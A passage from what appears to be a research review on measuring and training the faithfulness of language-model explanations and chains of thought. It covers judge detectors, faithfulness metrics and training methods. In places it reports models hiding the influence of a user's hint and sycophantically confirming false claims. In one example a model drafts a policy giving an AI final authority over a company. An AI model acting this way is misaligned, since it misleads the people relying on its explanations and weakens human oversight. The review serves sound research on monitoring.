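Angdembay and colleagues looked for this problem in the FaithCoT-Bench data. They measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The invented detector would score 0.79 overall but 0.5 within each group.

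In the real data, treating every wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of about 0.70. None of the calculated signals the researchers tested beat this, but an LLM judge reached 0.78 without seeing the correct answers. The table shows the results for right and wrong answers separately.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing steps (reversed) | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
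| Changes in the likely answer as the chain unfolds (reversed) | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Number of steps that earlier text doesn't support | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

For wrong answers, none of the calculated signals was detectably better than guessing, though modest effects remain possible. The judge did better, but it still rated the faithful chain as more suspicious in about a third of such pairs.

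Angdembay and colleagues somewhat overstate their conclusion that the calculated signals largely re-detect whether the answer is correct. A signal that tracked only correctness would also score 0.5 on right answers, and several scored well above that. However, the signal based on unsupported steps seems to work mainly by counting steps, since longer chains have more steps that could be unsupported.

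How much the correctness of the answer matters also depends on the labels. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 69% of the unfaithful chains came with wrong answers, but the counts in the original paper give 52%. Angdembay and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotators could probably see whether an answer was right, which may have influenced their judgement of the reasoning.

The judge's AUROC fell slightly on algebra, from 0.905 for right answers to 0.880 for wrong ones, and much more on logic questions, from 0.799 to 0.624. Algebra may be easier because a judge can check the steps by calculation. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, used with a single prompt, so a current model might do better.

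### A measure that points the wrong way

The first two signals in the table are marked "reversed" because they worked only when read in the opposite direction from the one intended. The first removes each step of a chain in turn and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes:

Step-removal score = average over steps of |*P*(answer | full chain) − *P*(answer | chain without the step)|

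Suppose a chain has three steps and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90. If removing each step in turn gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, the score is 0.05. A high score is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the written steps, and so that the chain is faithful. But chains the annotators considered unfaithful had higher scores on average, and the AUROC in the intended direction was 0.349.

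The reversal comes from the faithful chains with right answers, whose scores averaged 0.230, while the other three groups averaged between 0.371 and 0.405. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem can still work out the answer without one of the steps, so removing it changes little. A model justifying an answer that it couldn't have reached alone may depend more on its own text.

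The annotators may instead have been wrong. If a model can produce its answer without the written steps, it may have determined the answer before writing them, which would make the steps post-hoc reasoning even if they look sound to a reader. We can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the labels or the scores are wrong.

To avoid relying on annotators, Angdembay and colleagues took problems that two models had got wrong and added a user's suggestion of the right answer. They kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. The step-removal score still did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251. However, the comparison chains came from problems the models had already solved, where a missing step should matter least. Llama also solved 59% of the problems on which it had switched in a fresh attempt without the suggestion, so the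 suggestion may not have caused every switch.

Using a model's internal state may improve detection. On Llama's wrong answers, a simple classifier that read the internal state had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the judge, and combining them gave 0.70. However, this result comes from only 144 chains, and the classifier for Qwen detected no reliable signal in Qwen's wrong answers. Classifiers trained on wrong answers also failed on right answers, and vice versa.

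More training data might help, but it is hard to produce. Classifiers could recognise chains of reasoning that a model wrote when told to justify a given answer, but they could not reliably identify chains that people had labelled unfaithful.

### Planting damage in good reasoning

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by damaging a chain of reasoning themselves, so they know what a judge should find. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, started with 450 mathematical solutions, typically 13 steps long, in which people had approved every step.

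In one test, a language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed. For example, "add 19*x*" became "subtract 19*x*". Three judges saw either the altered step with the steps before it, or the whole solution. The researchers also showed them the original versions to count false alarms.

| Judge | One step: damaged, flagged | One step: sound, flagged | Whole solution: damaged, flagged | Whole solution: exact step found | Whole solution: sound, flagged |
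|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The judges flagged most of the damaged solutions, but also 40% to 55% of the sound ones. If one solution in ten contained a broken step, only about 21% of the solutions flagged at o4-mini's rates would be damaged. The judges identified the exact step much less often than they reported a problem, though when they reported a problem, they pointed to a step within two of the broken one 76% to 81% of the time. They tended to point to a step before the broken one.

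Errors in ordinary prose may be harder to find. The damaged steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols on average than those it missed. It caught 93% of changed numbers but 81% of moderate rewordings, though there were only 37 such rewordings. An explanation of a patient's rating usually contains few symbols.

Mittal and Arike also tested whether judges notice missing reasoning by deleting 10% to 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution. The judges rated completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 provided reference ratings after seeing the original solution and the deleted steps.

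| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Even with 70% of the middle steps removed, the judges gave an average rating of about 3 out of 4. Exactly how much they overrated the explanations is uncertain, because some of those steps may have been easy for a reader to fill in and the reference ratings also came from a model. But GPT-4.1 clearly gave higher ratings when it couldn't see what was missing. A judge that reads only the letter about the 74-year-old patient has the same difficulty, because nothing in the letter shows that the words "almost entirely" were dropped.

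All three judges are 2025 models, and each task used only one prompt. Newer judges or better prompts could reduce the false alarms and the overrating.

### Why sound reasoning isn't enough

Mittal and Arike call an explanation faithful if each step follows from the previous ones and no essential step is missing. A judge that applied this standard perfectly could still approve an explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

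A model that has memorised 17 × 24 = 408 could write that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Every step is correct and none is missing, but the model didn't use them to get the answer. Another model could produce the same text while really calculating, so no judge could tell which explanation is faithful by reading them.

A case from Angdembay and colleagues is more realistic. Llama-3.1-8B answered an algebra problem with option E. When a user suggested option B, the model produced a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion. The model's answers vary between attempts, so this one pair of answers doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the switch. If it did, a judge that checked every step of the derivation would still find nothing wrong.

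An explanation can also contain an error and still be faithful. If a model miscalculates 17 × 4 as 78, answers 418 as a result, and writes out that calculation, its explanation is faithful. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, the judge that looked for errors in each step had a lower F1 than the judge of overall faithfulness in 14 of 16 cases, which suggests that the annotators also distinguished errors from unfaithfulness.

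Checking the reasoning is still worthwhile, because a contradiction or a missing step can expose a bad argument.

### Testing the measures themselves

To test a measure of faithfulness directly, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tried to create such explanations by changing what a model treats as true.

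Suppose one version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good measure should therefore score it above the London explanation when applied to the first version. The researchers call the share of pairs that a measure ranks correctly its diagnosticity:

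Diagnosticity = share of pairs for which score(faithful) > score(unfaithful)

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions. The main experiments supplied the false facts in the prompt and used prepared explanations, so that each pair clearly expressed the difference. The table shows diagnosticity for five measures of chains of thought, with Qwen's result first and Gemma's second.

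| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the chain short | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.501, 0.300 | 0.468, 0.286 | 0.490, 0.465 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.554, 0.551 | 0.432, 0.266 | 0.515, 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.580, 0.599 | 0.579, 0.417 | 0.440, 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.561, 0.509 | 0.609, 0.581 | 0.510, 0.535 |
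| Comparing input contributions | 0.559, 0.598 | 0.318, 0.939 | 0.539, 0.506 | 0.490, 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent measure, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases, and the difference was statistically significant in five. But its average was only 0.55, so it would select the faithful explanation about 55 times in 100. Replacing the chain with dots worked well for Qwen on fact-checking, but for Gemma it selected the unfaithful explanation most of the time.

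These figures come from an early version of the paper. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava report that replacing the chain with dots ("filler tokens") performed best overall, and that performance varied between tasks and models. The ranking therefore seems too unstable to justify relying on the top measure.

The test also depends on whether the models absorbed the false facts. If they did, the faithful explanation should usually have been the more predictable text for the edited model. This was true nearly always for fact-checking but less than half the time for analogies, so the score of 0.939 in the analogy column may be weak evidence of faithfulness. The best evidence comes from fact-checking, where paraphrasing scored about 0.56 for both models.

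Measures that give only a yes-or-no verdict did much worse. With Qwen on fact-checking, a yes-or-no version of the paraphrase measure scored 0.278, compared with 0.561 for the version that used changes in probability. Part of the gap comes from the formula, which counts a tie as a failure. A measure that gave random verdicts would tie on half the pairs and score only 0.25. A simple version of simulatability scored close to zero, probably because it usually gave both explanations the same verdict, rather than because it rated the unfaithful one higher.

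A yes-or-no verdict is still of little use to someone with one letter to check if the verdict is usually the same for both explanations. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers tried four of the measures on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, diagnosticity rose in some tasks and fell in others.

### Comparing an explanation with another text

Some checks mainly compare texts. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trustworthiness score for explanations and tries it on six small models answering medical questions. Part of the score measures how similar the embedding of a model's explanation is to that of an expert's.

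The researchers found that this similarity can be badly misleading. A blank explanation scored 0.31, and "If you were a chatbot, how would you respond?" scored 0.46. A string of gibberish about a testbed, a chat session and an essay scored 0.88 against an expert's advice on pain relief for broken ribs.

To correct this, they multiply the similarity by a weight that depends on medical terms:

Weight = (shared medical terms / medical terms in the model's explanation)<sup>0.2</sup>

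The gibberish contained no medical terms, so its score fell to 0. But because the weight's exponent is small, an explanation that shares only a tenth of its medical terms with the expert's keeps 63% of its similarity score. Counting terms also doesn't measure how an explanation uses them. "Age matters far more than cholesterol" and "cholesterol matters far more than age" contain the same terms and would probably have similar embeddings.

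Very low embedding similarity between a rewrite and the original explanation is a reason to check the rewrite, but high similarity doesn't rule out a lost "may" or a change in emphasis, as with the reworded feature descriptions. Similarity to an expert's explanation is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the expert explains the medicine, not the model.

### Questions drawn from the explanation itself

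The score by Shailya and colleagues also has a part meant to measure faithfulness. A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the model under test says whether the explanation answers them:

Question score = questions the explanation answers / all questions

For the letter about the 74-year-old patient, one question might be "Which factors put the patient at risk?" The letter gives "age and cholesterol", so it passes, even though the rating depends almost entirely on age. The questions come from the letter, so they can't cover a reason that it left out.

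A high score can indicate that an explanation is specific and clear enough to answer questions about its own content, while a low score may come from vague text or from a model that struggles with the task. On one dataset, the six models scored 0.11 to 0.21, which is surprisingly low because the questions were written from the same text that should answer them.

Another test is to rewrite the explanation to support the opposite answer and check whether the model changes its answer. This can show that a model follows an explanation it is given. But a model that agrees with almost anything would do well, whether or not its own explanations were faithful.

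In another test, which is closer to the necessity tests described earlier, the model names five important words in its input, and the researchers hide them, first all together and then one at a time. If the model needs those words, it should answer that it no longer has enough information. However, the model Meditron scored 0.589 on one dataset partly because it tended to answer "Unknown" anyway.

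The final score combines plausibility *P* and faithfulness *F*, both between 0 and 1:

Trustworthiness = 2*PF* / (*P* + *F*)

The formula gives a low score when either faithfulness or plausibility is low, so an explanation can't score well just by being convincing. But making it more convincing still raises its score. If faithfulness stays at 0.4 while plausibility rises from 0.5 to 0.9, trustworthiness rises from 0.44 to 0.55. A reader would then have more reason to believe an explanation that was no more faithful, so it is safer to report the two parts separately.

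### Can a judge explain its verdict?

A clinic might have an LLM judge generate a reason for flagging a letter, so that a person can check the reason. But this reason is also a model's explanation, so it may be unfaithful too.

Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (*How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, 2025) tested the faithfulness of explanations from LLM evaluators that grade generated text and mark the passages that supposedly explain the grade. They altered the explanations in controlled ways and checked whether the final score changed. Explanations from several popular evaluators were not consistently faithful.

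These evaluators grade text in general, so the result doesn't show how often a judge of faithfulness would misstate its reasons. A verdict can be right even if the stated reason is wrong, but the wrong reason can still waste a reviewer's time, for example if the judge's explanation cites a sentence about cholesterol when the low score came from the letter's length.

A reviewer could test the reason by correcting the sentence and running the judge again. If the score stays the same, the sentence probably didn't determine it. But this tests only the judge, not whether the letter is right about the patient's rating.

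## Can training make explanations more consistent and more faithful?

Automatic checks can at best catch an unfaithful explanation after a model has written it. Prompting models to preserve certainty, or to paraphrase a question before answering it, helped only partly, so researchers have also tried training the models further. Most train for some form of consistency because they can measure it. It is less clear how much this training improves faithfulness.

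### Learning from consistent examples

A model may answer that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, then answer that penguins can't. Both answers are right, but anyone who relied on the explanation would have expected the model to say that penguins can fly.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, finetuned LLaMA-2-13B (trained the existing model further on a smaller dataset) with examples whose answers were consistent with the explanations. To build these examples, they started with pairs of questions and explanations. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions answerable from the explanation, and Claude 2 answered them with instructions to stay consistent with it.

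This training method can make a model more consistent by teaching it wrong answers. In the paper's own example, the consistent answer about penguins is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".

To score consistency, a language model read each explanation and predicted the answers to follow-up questions:

Consistency = follow-up answers that match the reader's prediction / all follow-up answers

On the four datasets used for finetuning, average consistency rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4% on related questions and from 73.7% to 77.1% on paraphrases of the original question, an overall relative gain of 4.5%. Chen and colleagues write that consistency improved on every dataset for both types of question, but their figures show a small drop on paraphrases of BoolQ, from 73.9% to 72.3%.

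Accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on average but fell on three of the seven other datasets. When LLaMA-2 wrote its own training data for one dataset, consistency still rose by 4.4%, but accuracy fell by 5.4%. Some of the main experiment's accuracy gain may therefore have come from the stronger models that wrote the data.

Unlike Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), the consistency score does not compare predictions made with and without the explanation, so it can rise because the model's answers have become more predictable. In one case, about the release dates of two superhero films, the explanation hardly changed but the model's answers to the follow-up questions did, and consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95. Chen and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate property and did not measure it.

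### Rewarding a model for describing itself correctly

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, directly reward agreement between a model's stated rules and its responses instead of supplying consistent examples. They ask the model how it handles a class of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and it writes a short rule. In a separate session, without seeing the rule, it responds to a concrete request of that kind. A scoring function rates how well the rule fits the response. The model produces several candidates, and reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

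Developers can use the same score to change the rules to fit the responses (explanation training), the responses to fit the rules (behaviour training), or both (mixed training).

The cleanest test involves imaginary coins. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads, and told it the chance for 50 of them. They then used explanation training on 40 of the others. The model stated a chance of heads *p*, and the researchers scored it against a run of the model's own flips with *h* heads and *t* tails:

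Score = [*h* log *p* + *t* log(1 − *p*)] / (*h* + *t*)

If the model produced 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated chance of heads of 0.7 would score −0.61, compared with −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. The score is highest when the stated chance equals the share of heads.

The team kept the last ten coins out of this training. On those coins, the match between the model's stated chances and its own flips rose from an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model trained on the true chances of the 40 training coins reached 0.62. Ten coins give only a rough estimate, but training the model on its own behaviour seems to have helped about as much as training it on the correct answers.

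The more realistic test was about refusals. The researchers trained the model on 756 requests from eight categories and prompted it to judge, from eight different moral viewpoints, whether each response followed the stated rule. After training, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 new borderline requests, with and without seeing the model's rules. The researchers also tested the model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on harmless requests from real users.

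| Training | NSG of the rules | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9% | 15.0% | 1% or 3%, depending on the comparison |
| Explanation | 81% | Smaller reduction | 3% |
| Mixed | 66% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour | −29% | 0.5% | 10% |

Before explanation training, the rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse. After training, the rules improved them a lot, and agreement also rose on two categories that the team had left out of training. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of the original 62%, but the team used only 200 questions, so they could have missed a drop of several points.

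### Matching the influences on answer and explanation

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compare the input words that influence a model's answer with those that influence its explanation. They estimate this influence mainly with LIME, which hides words and records how the probability of the output changes.

Researchers had a model write five explanations of its answer to each question and ranked them by how closely the words that influenced each explanation matched the words that influenced the answer. In one example, the model chose "windy" as the answer to a question about sailing, mostly because of the words "sails" and "windy". The same words influenced one of its explanations, while "calm seas" had more influence on another. The researchers then used preference training to make the best explanation more likely and the worst less likely.

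The average match for Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.182 to 0.206 on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. On ARC-Easy, the match rose from 0.120 to 0.149 and accuracy fell from 87.7% to 86.8%. Finetuning on the best explanations without the worst ones for contrast lowered the ECQA match to 0.107.

The gains carried over to two other datasets, although accuracy there fell by up to 3.6 points. They mostly did not carry over to other ways of estimating influence. LIME and a gradient-based method ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings would give the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement.

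They argue that the training didn't just exploit quirks of LIME, because scores also improved under a second way of comparing the influences. But that comparison used the same LIME estimates, so it can't rule out that the training exploited those quirks. Nguyen and colleagues object that this kind of test ignores what the explanation claims, and the same objection can be made against this measure.

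### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, train models to rely more on their chains of thought. They replace one step of a chain with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue from there, and measure how much less probable the original answer becomes:

Score = log *P*(answer | original chain) − log *P*(answer | changed chain)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is 1.10. The team kept examples that scored between 0.5 and 8, because models had usually ignored or corrected the false step in lower-scoring chains and written gibberish in higher-scoring ones. The team trained the models on the text after the false step, and added the correct answer to some examples to protect accuracy.

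One question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral. Before LIFT, Qwen3-4B gave four sensible reasons, but replacing any of them had no effect on its answer. After LIFT, it gave three reasons with scores of about 3, so replacing one made the answer roughly 20 times less probable.

The table compares each model after LIFT with the same model finetuned only on correct answers, on mathematics problems (GSM8K) and yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA).

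| Model | GSM8K score | GSM8K accuracy | StrategyQA score | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell by nine points, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report of no significant change in accuracy. Without correct answers in the training data, the trade-off was much larger. Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score reached 3.14, but its accuracy was only 39%.

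Two measures that Swaroop and colleagues did not train on also improved. One changes a step but keeps the rest of the chain, and the other cuts the chain short. Like the training score, both measure how much the answer depends on the text. LIFT teaches a model to continue from a false step instead of correcting it, which increases that dependence but may make the model more vulnerable to its own mistakes. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, annotators labelled chains unfaithful more often when the answer depended heavily on single steps.

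Even when an answer depends on every written step, it can also depend on something the chain of thought omits, such as a hint in the prompt about a professor's opinion. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to avoid such omissions. They reward a chain if a second model can use it to predict what the answer would have been without the hint. When a chain fails this test, the model being trained rewrites it to state the hint's influence and then trains on the new version.

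On one dataset, the second model detected 87% of the hints that had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The training also worked for hints it hadn't included, but it barely worked for hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Accuracy typically changed by 1 to 2 points.

For ordinary follow-up questions without hints, predictions improved by only about 2 points. Hase and Potts also had the second model predict without seeing the reasoning, and found that on two of four datasets the improvement came from changes in the answers. They trained on hints and on ordinary follow-up questions, and neither kind of training helped with the other kind of question.

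### The case for self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for self-consistency much more widely. Ordinary training scores each response separately. A model that defers to a user's mistaken opinion may still write a sensible-looking response, and the fault becomes clear only beside its response to a user with the opposite opinion. They therefore propose adding a term that scores related responses together:

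Objective = ordinary training score + λ × average consistency of related responses

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. The method is appealing partly because checking whether two responses agree is usually easier than writing the right response, and often doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The same method could also cover paraphrased questions, irrelevant details about the user, and explanations that should match behaviour. The position paper accepts that this might reduce accuracy somewhat, but argues that a model that explained itself consistently could be useful where current systems are too unpredictable to trust.

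Consistency training can strengthen a model's faults as well as remove them. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave models faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was sycophancy, for example confirming a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. The training generally made models exploit loopholes in a scoring system less, but it more often made sycophancy worse. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

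Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency weakens faults that come and go and strengthens those that persist across different inputs. Their experiments trained answers rather than explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about faithfulness. But unfaithful explanations can also persist across inputs. If a model always cites qualifications when a candidate's sex affected its choice, rewarding it for giving the same explanation each time would reinforce the omission.

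### An explanation that never changes

The simplest way for a model to give consistent explanations is to use a stock one, such as "age is the main factor" for every patient.

In the Self-CTRL experiments, models without safeguards often ended up claiming to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions, added other rewards and limited how far the model could drift from its original behaviour.

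Some of the rules the model states after explanation training still look like stock phrases. When asked how it handles requests about human control over AI, the model said it would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems or describe methods of suicide. It then drafted a policy giving an AI assistant final authority over a company's priorities, and the judges all found that this followed the rule. Its rules for hate speech and for vulnerable audiences also listed extreme harms that had little to do with those categories.

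Such rules can still be informative. A reader who learns that the model refuses only extreme requests will correctly expect it to comply with most borderline ones, which may account for much of the high NSG. Researchers could test whether each rule is specific to its category by swapping rules between categories. If a rule about hate speech predicted responses to questions about AI control equally well, the model would have learned one general description rather than ten specific ones.

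The coin test avoids this problem because the correct answer differs from coin to coin. Stating the same chance for every coin can't raise *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0. Tests of other explanations need similar variety, such as some patients whose ratings depend on age and others whose ratings depend on cholesterol.

### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

Training can also make an explanation true by changing the behaviour it describes. In one Self-CTRL example, a user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit" and point out minority candidates who might struggle. The original model had a rule against discriminatory content but offered to help. Explanation training weakened the rule until it no longer covered the request, while behaviour training made the model refuse.

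The weaker rule is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model does, but the refusal is better for applicants. Changing the behaviour to match the explanation is an improvement when the explanation describes something the model ought to do anyway and tests confirm that it now does so without new harm. For example, a hiring model that claims to ignore a candidate's sex should be trained to ignore it. But if a model claims that all birds can fly and correctly answers that penguins can't, training should change the explanation.

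In medicine, the right choice depends on evidence outside the model. If a model's explanations wrongly describe it as weighing age and cholesterol equally, training could make them accurate by changing how the model rates patients. That would help only if the new ratings predicted heart disease at least as well as the old ones. Training also wouldn't correct letters the clinic had already sent, because those describe ratings the model produced before the training.

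Behaviour training does not necessarily make explanations more useful. In Self-CTRL, it lowered the rules' NSG from −9% to −29%. The researchers suggest that the rules stayed vague, so the model's responses could satisfy its own judges even though Gemini interpreted the rules differently.

Admoni and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of change by having the trained model explain the original model's answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on ECQA, this gave a match of 0.202, close to the 0.206 when the trained model also chose the answers. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the match rose from 0.225 to only 0.227 with the original model's answers, but to 0.247 with the trained model's own. Nearly all of the smaller model's gain therefore depended on having the trained model choose the answers too.

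### What would a convincing result need?

A model can learn to score well on one measure of faithfulness without becoming more faithful, so researchers should test it with a different kind of measure from the one used in training. For example, after training a model to describe its refusals, they could change one feature of a request at a time and check whether the model's stated rule explains which versions it refuses.

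They should also reword the inputs in ways the model hasn't seen in training and measure faithfulness for each wording. They should report accuracy separately, using enough questions to detect a modest loss.

| Study | Different measure of faithfulness | New wordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | None | Yes, for consistency only | Higher on average, lower on three of seven new datasets |
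| Pres and colleagues (Self-CTRL) | NSG, with a different model as judge | New requests and categories, but not rewordings | Little change, on 200 questions |
| Admoni and colleagues | Other estimates of influence, with little carry-over | New datasets, but not rewordings | Small changes, with larger losses on new datasets |
| Swaroop and colleagues | Two, both based on dependence on the text | None | Mixed, from a 9-point loss to a 7-point gain |
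| Hase and Potts | No carry-over between hints and ordinary questions | New hints, but not rewordings | Usually within 1 to 2 points |

A clinic could meet these requirements in one experiment. It would train the model on some patients, then test it on others, using new wordings of the doctor's question and changing age and cholesterol one at a time. It would also have the trained model explain the original model's ratings. If those explanations improved, the model would have learned to explain the existing ratings better. If only the explanations of its own new ratings improved, the training would probably have changed how it rates patients, and the clinic would need to check the new ratings against actual cases of heart disease before using them.
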